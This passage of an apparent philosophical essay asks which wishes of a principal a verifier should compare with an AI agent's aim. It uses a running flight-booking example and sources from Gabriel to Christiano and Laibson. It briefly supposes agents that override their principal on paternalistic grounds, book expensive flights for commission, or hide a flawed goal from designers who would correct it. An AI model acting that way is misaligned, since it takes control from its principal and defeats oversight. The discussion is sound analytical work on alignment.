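The traveller can also be wrong about plain facts. Suppose she asks for a flight to Lisbon this Friday because she thinks she has a meeting there that evening, but the meeting is a week later. The agent has found the correct date in her email. It can book this Friday, which is what she wants now but gets her there a week early, or the following Friday, which is what she would want if she checked her diary. It would do best to point out the mistake, but it may not be able to reach her before the fares go up. The verifier has to decide which of these wishes to compare with the agent's aim.

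### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes six things an AI could be aligned with, thinking mainly of one person and one AI. They could lead to different bookings:

| Target | What the AI does | The traveller's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The €60 ticket this Friday, even though it lands on Saturday |
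| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | A flight that lands this Friday before the evening |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | This Friday at noon, because she has turned down early flights before |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A flight next Friday |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Possibly none, if she badly needs a rest |
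| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Possibly a train, if they think flying is wrong |

Gabriel sets instructions aside because an AI may take them too literally, as happened when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Expressed intentions are better, but they can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. An AI can infer revealed preferences from behaviour it observes. However, many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely face, and people also choose things that harm them.

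Using informed preferences as the standard would avoid many mistakes, but somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences people actually show. A rational, well-informed person can also have cruel or self-destructive wishes, which this standard would leave in place. Gabriel favours values as the standard instead, because they can combine some direction by the principal with moral limits.

The **current wish** is what the principal wants when giving the instruction, given their beliefs at the time. It is closest to what Gabriel calls expressed intentions, though it includes wishes the principal has not expressed. The **informed wish** is what the principal would want done if they knew specified facts and reasoned without specified errors. It fits what Gabriel calls informed preferences. An AI could promote well-being or values against all the principal's wishes, informed or not, so neither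 is a version of what the principal wants. An agent that helps a well-informed traveller carry out a cruel plan may be intent-aligned, even if it is faulty in other respects.

### The case for the current wish

The traveller's current wish exists before the agent acts, so it satisfies Großmann's demand for a target that doesn't depend on the outcome. Identifying it doesn't require imagining a better-informed version of her. The verifier can ask her what she wants and usually rely on her answer.

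There is also a moral argument for serving her current wish. The trip, the money and the time are hers, and serving that wish leaves the decisions to her, including bad ones.

The wrong date makes this harder to apply, because she can't satisfy both her current wish to fly this Friday and her current wish to fly in for her meeting. The meeting matters more, since it is her only reason for wanting the flight. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses a view of this kind held by the philosopher Donald Hubin, who gives authority to what a person wants for its own sake and to whatever really serves it. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks a bottle of petrol contains gin. He needs to correct his belief about the bottle, not his wish for gin. Similarly, a verifier could fault the booking for this Friday by comparing it with the traveller's purpose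 of getting to her meeting.

This approach handles many mistakes in everyday errands, but the verifier has to decide how far back to trace her purposes. She wants the flight so that she can attend the meeting, perhaps to win a contract that would give her a secure job. An agent that served only the goal of a secure job could cancel the trip and apply for other jobs for her. The approach also helps less when someone wants a thing for its own sake but has false beliefs about it. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible.

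To find out whether the agent is serving the principal's current wishes or her informed wishes, the verifier needs a case where the agent has evidence that the principal lacks or has overlooked, such as an email with the correct date.

### Naming the facts and the errors

Let *F* be the set of facts added to the principal's beliefs, replacing any beliefs they contradict, and let *E* be the set of errors removed from her reasoning. Her informed wish, *W*(*F*, *E*), is what she would want done after those changes. If both sets are empty, *W* is her current wish.

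Correcting an error doesn't always require new facts. Suppose the traveller picks the early €95 flight over the €140 one to save money, although she knows she would need a €50 taxi to catch it. She has all the figures but has not added them up. With the taxi, the early flight would cost her €145, so it would not save her money.

The phrase "her informed wish" has no definite meaning until someone has specified *F* and *E*, because each addition can change the answer. Suppose *E* is empty and the facts come in one at a time:

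| Facts added | What she would want |
|---|---|
| None | A flight this Friday |
| The meeting is a week later | A flight next Friday |
| She can also attend by video | To stay at home |
| The client will only sign a contract in person | A flight next Friday |

A verifier who stopped at the third row would fail an agent for making a booking that the fourth row supports. More information does not always bring *W* closer to what she would want if she knew everything, and it may be hard to justify stopping at any particular fact.

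### Full information

One way to avoid choosing where to stop is to add every fact. Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for a person, not how an assistant should act. In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for confronting the person with facts and logic, repeatedly and vividly.

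Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a version with an imaginary adviser:

1. Take an actual person, A, with all her ignorance and confusion.
2. Give her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of her own make-up, history and circumstances. Call the result A+.
3. Ask A+ what she would want A to want, if she were about to find herself in A's position.

Step 3 isn't about what A+ wants for herself, because her situation is so different from A's. For example, A+ has no use for more information, while A may need it badly.

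Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. In Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and surroundings, and Lonnie-Plus's opinion only reflects those facts. A verifier could therefore find out what is wrong with Lonnie and learn a good deal about what he would want if informed, without having to imagine Lonnie-Plus.

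Some philosophers doubt that there is any reason to prefer informed desires. David Enoch compares correcting desires to maintaining a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, no reading could be wrong, and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argues that if a person's desires likewise make things good for her, there is no reason to correct them first. Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it. The traveller wants a flight that will get her to Lisbon on the day of her meeting, and she wrongly believes that this Friday's flight will do so.

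### Objections to the all-knowing adviser

Sobel defends informed desires against Enoch, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he had argued that the full-information approach is unworkable because nobody could know what all of a person's options would be like for her. In his example, an adviser who had experienced many of her possible first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Sobel reports that David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb also doubted that anyone could make such a complete forecast.

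*Against utilitarianism*, an essay by Gwern, sets out the alternatives Sobel considers. An adviser who has not lived the lives she compares may lack information that only experience provides. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach conflicting verdicts, and it is unclear how to combine them.

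Rosati adds that only different kinds of people can appreciate certain different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate both fully, an adviser would have to change so much that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen to her. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much this hurts them. An adviser who understood the hurt would need that empathy, and so might care about things the actual person does not. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

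Informed wishes can be a misleading standard even for a flight booking. A traveller who wants to fly to Lisbon might refuse to board the plane if she had vividly imagined every air accident on record. She would then know more than she does now, but it would be odd to conclude that she does not really want to go. Railton acknowledges that giving a person all this information may disturb the wishes one is trying to measure, so he recommends caution.

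### Correcting only what bears on the task

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. They might not defeat an account that defines a person's good as what she would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Railton thinks we often have definite answers about what someone would want after a limited change in belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving.

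Railton suggests that many such small changes might add up to full information, if their order does not affect the result. He calls this "a big 'if'", and the evidence that people construct some preferences as they answer gives further reason for doubt. A verifier of a single task does not need to know what the principal would want with full information. Learning the date of her meeting would not turn the traveller into a different person, and what she would then want is fairly obvious.

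The limit has to include every fact relevant to the trip's purpose. Otherwise, the verifier could stop at the video link and miss the client's demand for a signature. But because the check concerns the agent's aim, the verifier can leave out facts the agent neither knew nor had reason to look for.

In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a way to make such corrections. ("CEV" is his proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more.) He imagines someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI with an accurate model of this person would predict that they will drink it. If the AI could separate the person's values from their beliefs, it could replace the beliefs with its own, run the model again and find that they want water.

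Yudkowsky would not let the AI add new desires in the same way. He accepts that he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give him any. He would rather have the AI judge future experiences by his current values. This partly answers Rosati, because the person whose wishes the AI consults still cares about the same things. But Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so separating values from beliefs might be difficult.

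Gwern's essay suggests a different reply to Sobel, allowing the adviser to make mistakes. That would suit a verifier, who needs only a good estimate of the traveller's informed wish. However, an estimate can be good only if there is a right answer. There probably is one about the date of the flight, but there may be none about a 22-hour layover if she would construct her preference on the spot.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, addresses Rosati's concern that a person's ideals may conflict with her current motives. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among those motives. For example, a traveller who wishes she were someone who flew less has that wish now, so an agent can take it into account without inventing a wiser version of her.

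### Overriding the principal

An agent that follows informed wishes may do the opposite of what the principal asked. The traveller may be grateful if the agent switches her booking to the right Friday. But the agent might also spend another €35 of her money because it decides she would refuse the €60 ticket if she understood what a night in an airport is like. It might even decide she would stay at home if she faced up to the state of her savings.

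An anti-paternalist would object that these are her decisions and that she is entitled to make them badly. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, because an agent that always knew her informed wish would still be making her decisions for her. Appeals to informed wishes can also make interference harder to dispute than open paternalism, because someone who overrules her can claim to be obeying her informed wish and dismiss her protests as the result of ignorance.

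People have wishes about who decides, as well as about what happens. If the traveller learned she had the wrong date, she would probably want next Friday's flight, but she would also want the agent to have told her about the mistake before changing anything. An agent that served all of her informed wishes would therefore tell her first if it could.

Once she knows the date, her current wish takes it into account. She might say that she still wants to go this Friday and spend a week in the city, and then the agent has nothing left to correct. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues for a similar limit on Railton's account. What a person's informed self could reasonably want her to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to her. Her informed self could easily tell her the date of a meeting, but could not easily convey a lifetime of experience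 with airports.

This answer fails if the agent can always claim that she has not thought hard enough or imagined the layover vividly enough. Brandt and Railton both require vivid awareness of the facts, and without an agreed test for it, nobody could show that she had reached it. For a single task, it would be safer to include in *E* only errors that she would recognise once someone pointed them out, such as the forgotten taxi. (Whether she would approve of a particular booking if shown it is a separate question, and a possible comparator in its own right.)

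Sometimes the agent can't ask. If the principal is asleep and fares go up at midnight, the agent has to guess what she would want. Booking the flight she asked for, when the meeting isn't happening, would hardly show her more respect than acting on that guess. A refundable ticket for next Friday would leave her free to disagree in the morning. But if she had told the agent never to depart from her instructions, even booking that ticket would be hard to defend, unless she clearly didn't mean that rule to cover such a case.

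### The standard of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither current nor informed preferences are the right target for a general-purpose assistant. An AI that serves a person's current preferences may also change them in undesirable ways. The paper calls informed preferences "a partial solution", because people's preferences also change for reasons other than learning or reflection, and the new preferences may then be no better informed than the old ones.

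They also argue that preferences are sometimes incomplete. Suppose the only flight that would get the traveller to a friend's wedding would make her miss her daughter's school play. She may know everything relevant and still not rank one event above the other, in which case the agent can't determine whether to book the flight from either her current wish or her informed wish.

Their alternative is to align an AI with standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest some of what this ideal involves, though society would have to settle the details. A good assistant is aware of how little it knows about the person's preferences, and does not assume that those preferences carry over from one situation to another. If a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and does not pretend to know which option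 is best. It understands the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train AI systems in roughly this way. Raters usually judge whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they would want as users. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, though researchers often call them preferences.

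Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has less force for single tasks. They think matching people's preferences can be reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people often know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. But people who know how to make these trade-offs can still be wrong about the facts. The traveller who has the wrong date may know exactly how much an early start is worth to her, but the agent still has to decide what to do about her mistake.

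The ideal of a good assistant would not replace the comparator in a check of intent alignment either. An AI could follow the rules of good assistance for their own sake, without trying to do what its principal wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so a verifier would need some knowledge of those preferences to judge how well the assistant had learned them. But the standard can settle some cases in which current and informed wishes conflict. If the agent found the right date and could have told the traveller but didn't, it was a poor assistant, whichever Friday it booked.

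## What the principal would endorse if asked

A verifier can also start with what the agent did. The verifier imagines showing the traveller the ticket and considers whether she would approve, instead of working out which flight she would want and comparing it with the booking. **Counterfactual endorsement** is the approval a principal would give if someone showed them the AI's act under specified conditions.

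### Approving and choosing

The traveller's informed wish is for the option she would choose, whereas endorsement is her verdict on a single act, so she may endorse several different acts. Suppose a neighbour has offered to drive her to the airport, so the 6 a.m. flight would cost her €95 with no taxi fare. If she knew all this, she would choose that flight. But if the agent had booked the noon flight for €140, she might look at the ticket and decide that a night's sleep is worth the extra €45. She would then endorse the noon flight even though it doesn't match her informed wish. She would neither choose nor endorse the €60 ticket with the 22-hour layover.

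Endorsement is therefore an easier standard to meet, and the verifier needs less knowledge to apply it. The verifier only needs to know that the noon flight is acceptable to her, not how she would rank it against the early one. The verifier can also use endorsement when the principal has no ranking. If she can't decide between a friend's wedding and her daughter's school play, she has no informed wish for the agent to follow, but she might approve of either decision.

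Asking what the principal would endorse sets a low bar, which is a drawback when the verifier is checking the agent's motive. An agent that earns commission could always book the most expensive flight the principal would put up with. She would approve of every ticket, though the agent was never trying to do what she wants. The verifier can make the test stricter by asking whether she would still approve if she also knew the agent's reasons. She would be much less likely to approve of a flight that the agent chose for its higher commission.

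### Approval-directed agents

Christiano has proposed building AI agents around a standard of this kind. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, his essay on that website, describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, which chooses each action in two steps:

1. Estimate the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

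Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. If Arthur can understand ordinary language, its designers could ask it in a sentence to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

This differs from trying to win Hugh's actual approval. An agent trying to get a good rating from the traveller would book the layover if she were going to see only the price. Arthur would not, because it predicts how someone who understands the whole itinerary would rate the booking.

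Arthur's rule is also stricter than a pass mark, because it allows only the highest-rated option. If the traveller would rate the three flights 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, Arthur would book the second, the €95 flight, whereas a pass mark of 0.7 would allow either direct flight. A verifier who uses endorsement as the comparator has to say which rule applies.

Christiano thinks this design is safer than one in which an agent pursues a goal. An agent given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because its designers would correct it if they noticed. He expects an approval-directed agent to fail more mildly. For example, if Hugh were apathetic and would only glance at each proposal, Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice.

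The design also commits its makers to few decisions in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of there, which may include correcting a flaw in Arthur's own reasoning or asking Hugh. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes prefer to be consulted even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

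The drawback of this safety is that Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh. At chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. To address this, Christiano proposes imagining a Hugh with more time, powerful computers and many assistants, but this makes him less like the real Hugh. Arthur might also find actions that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano hopes to prevent this by having Arthur choose its reasoning steps by Hugh's approval too, since Hugh would not approve of a search for his mistakes. The Arbital essay argues for the design but doesn't test it, and Christiano leaves open whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without it pursuing goals internally.

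### Specifying the conditions

*Abstract approval-direction*, a companion essay on Arbital, describes an agent that picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". Christiano notes that a formal version would need to define both this phrase and "the operator". For a flight booking, someone has to specify at least what the traveller sees, who shows it to her, in what order, how long she has to think, and whether she already knows how the trip turned out.

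Changing one of these can reverse her verdict. Suppose she refuses any overnight wait, and otherwise approves any fare at most €50 above the cheapest she has seen. The agent has booked the noon flight for €140.

| What she sees | Cheapest option | Extra cost of the noon flight | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct flights | €95 | €45 | Approves |
| All three flights | €60 | €80 | Disapproves |
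| All three, with €70 added to the €60 fare for a hotel | €95 | €45 | Approves |

Both displays are accurate. The second includes everything in the first and adds a ticket she would never take, yet seeing it turns her against the noon flight. One could call her reaction an error, since a flight she would refuse shouldn't affect her view of the others. But she might reply that she learned from the €60 fare what a seat to Lisbon can cost, and that €140 now seems like a lot.

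Real people's verdicts probably also depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino players often chose one bet over another but gave the other a higher price when they priced each separately. Pricing a bet is different from approving of it, but a similar reversal could happen with the traveller. Her informed wish comes from comparing flights side by side, while her endorsement may come from looking at one ticket, so the two could favour different flights even if she had the same facts both times.

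The source and order of the information may also matter, as Liu's sales messages and Nisbett and Wilson's row of stockings suggest. An agent that presents its own booking can influence the principal's verdict, so a neutral description would be a better test.

Christiano allows Hugh only a few hours to think because longer reflection could change what Hugh cares about or convince him that he lives in a simulation. Christiano suggests imagining Hugh at his desk under normal conditions. For the traveller, a few minutes of thought might be closer to how she decides about flights, although she might then forget to count a taxi fare.

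Hindsight causes a different problem, which Christiano illustrates with a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead judge the action by what Arthur knew. He could also penalise a disaster far more than excessive caution. If a safe crossing earned 1, a collapse 0 and turning back 0.995, Arthur would turn back.

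Similarly, a traveller who judged bookings by their results would approve of a reckless 20-minute connection whenever she happened to make it. This is another reason to follow Großmann's advice and set the standard before the outcome is known.

These conditions are easy to create, unlike a fully informed version of the traveller, because the verifier can show her a ticket and ask. But once she has seen one display, her answer to the next will reflect both. The verifier can therefore observe her first reaction under only one set of conditions, and must estimate the rest from other facts about her or from the reactions of people like her.

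### When asking changes the answer

Suppose the traveller tells the agent to book her a birthday weekend and keep the destination secret. The agent chooses Porto, which she would love to discover at the airport. If the verifier showed her the booking, she would be annoyed that the surprise was gone, and the test would count against the kind of booking she wanted.

This is an instance of the *conditional fallacy*, which the philosopher Robert Shope described in 1978. According to Southwood's *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, a theory commits this fallacy when the imagined circumstances differ from the actual ones in a way that makes the theory wrong about the actual ones. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* gives the example of a shy chameleon that is green when unobserved but blushes red whenever people look at it. A theory that defines a red thing as one that would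 look red to observers wrongly implies that the chameleon is red even when no one is looking.

The philosopher Michael Smith offers one remedy, which Suikkanen explains with a squash player so angry after losing that he would hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands. A calm and rational version of him would shake hands, but it doesn't follow that the angry player should. Smith would ask what the rational version would want the angry player to do, and the answer is to avoid the handshake. As in Railton's account, the imagined person acts as an adviser, and the situation being judged is still the angry player's.

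The verifier can do the same for the birthday trip by asking what the traveller, if she had seen the booking, would want for the version of herself who hasn't. She could answer, "Book it, and don't tell me." Suikkanen points out that this method can't help with the chameleon, which has no rational counterpart to give advice. The method is also hard to use in theories about what a whole group would agree to, because the members of an imagined group can agree only on how they themselves will live. Neither problem arises with a single principal. People often approve arrangements for themselves in another state, for example by asking a friend to take their car keys if they get drunk.

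People may also want to be asked, even when they would say yes. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. That he would have said yes doesn't answer his complaint, which is that you didn't ask. His advice to someone who hadn't asked would be to leave the book alone. A traveller might feel the same about an agent that spent an extra €45 on her behalf without asking.

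### Hypothetical consent

The principal would complain that the agent had no permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that hypothetical agreement can't give permission, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was responding to John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice on the grounds that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes.

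In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, and argues that the player about to win would have agreed before the game to a rule that such hands be abandoned. Dworkin thinks this argument only draws attention to the rule's fairness, and that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

In another example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday wouldn't make it fair to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

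Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious, bleeding man. If the man would have consented at the time, that helps to justify the treatment, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. He was already inclined to consent when the doctor had to decide, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. This suggests that a verifier should ask whether the principal would have approved at the time of the act, in circumstances close to the real ones.

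Dworkin's objection is about what others may do to a person, but a check of intent alignment is about what the agent was trying to do. A verifier can judge whether a booking suits the traveller by asking whether she would have approved it, without claiming that this hypothetical approval authorised the agent to spend her money.

Enoch considers another objection, that hypothetical consent does no work. Applied to the noon flight, it goes like this:

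1. The booking is acceptable because the traveller would approve of it.
2. She would approve of it because it lets her sleep.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the booking is acceptable because it lets her sleep.
5. So her hypothetical approval does nothing to justify it.

Enoch grants the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. She might approve for many other reasons, such as a fear of driving in the dark. If the booking would be acceptable whichever reason she had, her approval better explains why it is acceptable. He compares this to chemistry, where a substance's solubility in water can explain its effect on an organism, even though different physical structures can make a substance soluble.

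Enoch compares two unconscious patients to show when hypothetical consent matters. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because of her commitments as a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch is unsure whether the doctor may treat the first patient, but he is confident that doing so would be more troubling than treating the second. The first patient identifies with her refusal, while the second may see his fear as something to overcome.

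Enoch concludes that autonomy covers two concerns. *Nonalienation* is about whether a person's life fits their deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can help protect it. *Sovereignty* is about who has the final say. If Enoch's daughter withholds the salt for the sake of his health and he insists on having it, none of his deep commitments are at stake, but the decision is still his, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

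Both concerns could arise with the €60 ticket, which lands on Saturday. If the traveller's religion forbids her to travel on Saturdays, booking it would violate a deep commitment, and the agent should consider what she would say even if it can't reach her. Most preferences about flights are much shallower, and mainly her control over her own money and time is at stake. An agent can respect that control only by actually asking her or by staying within what she has authorised. If the agent could have messaged her before paying for the noon flight, it is a weak defence to say that she would have approved.

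### Who chooses the conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a problem for any standard that relies on an idealised version of a person, because there are many ways to idealise someone and the resulting versions may disagree. Carlsmith is criticising the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever their idealised version would value, but the same problem arises in choosing the conditions under which a principal would be asked for endorsement.

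He considers three ways to choose among idealisations. The first is to find one that is best regardless of what the person thinks, such as giving them all the facts. But the order in which they learn the facts may affect what they conclude, and the facts don't determine whether they should judge in a calm mood or a passionate one. The second is to use the method of reflection the person already favours. But they may be torn between several, or come to doubt their favourite when it would require giving up something they cherish. The third is to use the method their idealised self would favour. This is circular, and many methods, including some kinds of brainwashing, would produce a self that favours them.

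Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Deciding whether her idealised self has read the book is therefore a judgement about values as well as about what she should know.

Carlsmith also discusses the replies that all reasonable methods might lead to similar conclusions and that, even if they don't, they may agree on some things. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks. But he treats these selves as possible advisers without final authority, and thinks the actual person has to decide which of them to listen to.

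The reply from partial agreement works better for a flight than for a whole system of values. Under all three displays, the traveller in the table would reject the €60 ticket and approve of the €95 flight, so the verifier can be fairly confident about both. Her verdict on the noon flight depends on the display. If the verifier picks one display and reports only that she would have approved, the verifier has made a choice for her without disclosing it.

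She could make that choice herself before the agent starts, perhaps by telling it to compare only direct flights and to include the cost of getting to the airport. This would be an actual decision, so it would give her some of the control that hypothetical approval can't. But she could also choose badly. If she asks to see only prices, she may approve of the €60 ticket on Thursday and wish on Friday night that she had asked about the layover.

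## Which moment's wishes count when the principal changes

A traveller may approve of the €60 ticket on Thursday and regret it on Friday night. Her current wish is by definition the one she has when she gives the instruction. But people's wishes can change between giving an instruction and living with the result, often for reasons unrelated to the agent. The verifier then has to decide which moment's wishes to compare with the agent's aim.

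### Rankings that reverse as a date approaches

Some of these changes happen without new information or new tastes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) concludes that someone who makes the best plan she can today generally won't follow it later, even if everything turns out as she expected. This is because of how people *discount* the future, or give less weight to later benefits. If she cares less about drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is far off, she will care more as it gets closer. Within his model, Strotz proves that her plans stay consistent only if each further period of delay reduces a benefit's weight by the same proportion.

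*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a simple pattern of discounting that breaks this rule. An immediate benefit has a weight of 1, a benefit one period away has a weight of βδ, a benefit two periods away has a weight of βδ², and so on. Here δ is an ordinary discount for each period, and β is an extra reduction for anything that is not immediate.

Suppose an airline owes the traveller compensation and offers her €100 in one month or €150 in two. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, she halves the value of any money she cannot have at once:

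| When she compares them | €100 at month 1 | €150 at month 2 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 50 | 75 | €150 |
| Month 1 | 100 | 75 | €100 |

Impatience alone would not cause this reversal. If she halved the value of money for every month of delay, the payments would be worth 50 and 37.5 to her at month 0, and 100 and 75 at month 1, so she would prefer the €100 both times. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) describes a similar reversal without money. Quasi-hyperbolic discounters tend to choose a 15-minute massage now over a 20-minute one in an hour, but prefer the longer massage when both are delayed by a week.

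A **time-inconsistent principal** is a person whose ranking of the same options changes as the moment of choice approaches or passes. Suppose the traveller tells her agent at month 0 to wait for the €150, and at month 1 to take the €100. She is sincere and has the facts right both times. Bratman's point that people usually stick to their intentions doesn't help once she has reconsidered.

A verifier who sees only the two messages cannot tell whether she is time-inconsistent. If her boiler broke in the meantime and she needs €100 immediately, her circumstances have changed, and the agent has an obvious reason to do as she now asks.

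### Whether one ranking is the real one

One view is that the traveller really wants the €150 and that her impatience gets in the way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) bases a model of online platforms on this assumption. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them, when the guest was hoping he would take the bowl away. Each user in the model has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and the model treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones.

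The user looks through a series of posts or videos:

1. Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2, as long as it is still interested. *W* is the value of what she could otherwise be doing.
2. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*. It therefore enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average before it has had enough.
3. Each item has a probability *p* of making system 1 go straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants. Once system 2 has had enough, she therefore stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs her *W*.

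Adding these up gives:

Net benefit to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, changes to the content have these effects:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
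| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | None, as she stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content harder to stop, sessions will grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so it fails because it misreads them, much as Christiano's apple-buyer misread H. A verifier who treated the user's behaviour as her wish would make the same mistake and pass the platform. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

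Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the assumption that a consistent chooser exists underneath a person's impulses. They discuss an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack when choosing in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than when choosing after lunch. The time of day is not a good reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't infer from this whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

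Removing a person's errors may not reveal what they prefer. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit do not settle the choice, SuperReasoner can also take whichever is at the front without making an error, so removing Joe's errors would reveal no hidden preference. An informed wish could have the same problem, because more than one ranking may remain after the verifier has corrected every error in *E*.

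Infante and colleagues accept some claims that people choose against their real preferences. They agree that someone who pays more than necessary for identical energy is probably making a mistake, and that a model with two systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit. A verifier therefore needs evidence about the particular person. If the traveller has complained for years about spending money too soon, and keeps her savings where she can't easily reach them, the verifier has some reason to treat the patient ranking as her real preference. Without such evidence, the verifier knows only that she ranked the options differently on two dates.

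### Ulysses contracts

Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, discuss several rules for deciding which of a person's selves should have authority, such as the present one, the earliest one or the majority. They find all of these rules arbitrary unless we first explain what makes someone the same person over time. A verifier could use the principal's wish when she gives the instruction, when the agent acts, or when she looks back, or it could use some weighting of the three.

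In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A *Ulysses contract* binds the person who makes it against a wish she expects to have later. The traveller would be making one if she told her agent, "Wait for the €150, even if I ask you to take the €100."

Strotz offers some support for the wish at the time of instruction. He would trust a person to divide her resources among future dates, provided none of them is close, since nobody can better compare her needs in those years. At month 0 both payments are still in the future, so on this view she is a good judge of them. Strotz is more worried about people who bind themselves to get something immediately, like a man who sells himself into bondage. But he offers this only as a practical suggestion, and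 he thinks the ethical questions may be unanswerable because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

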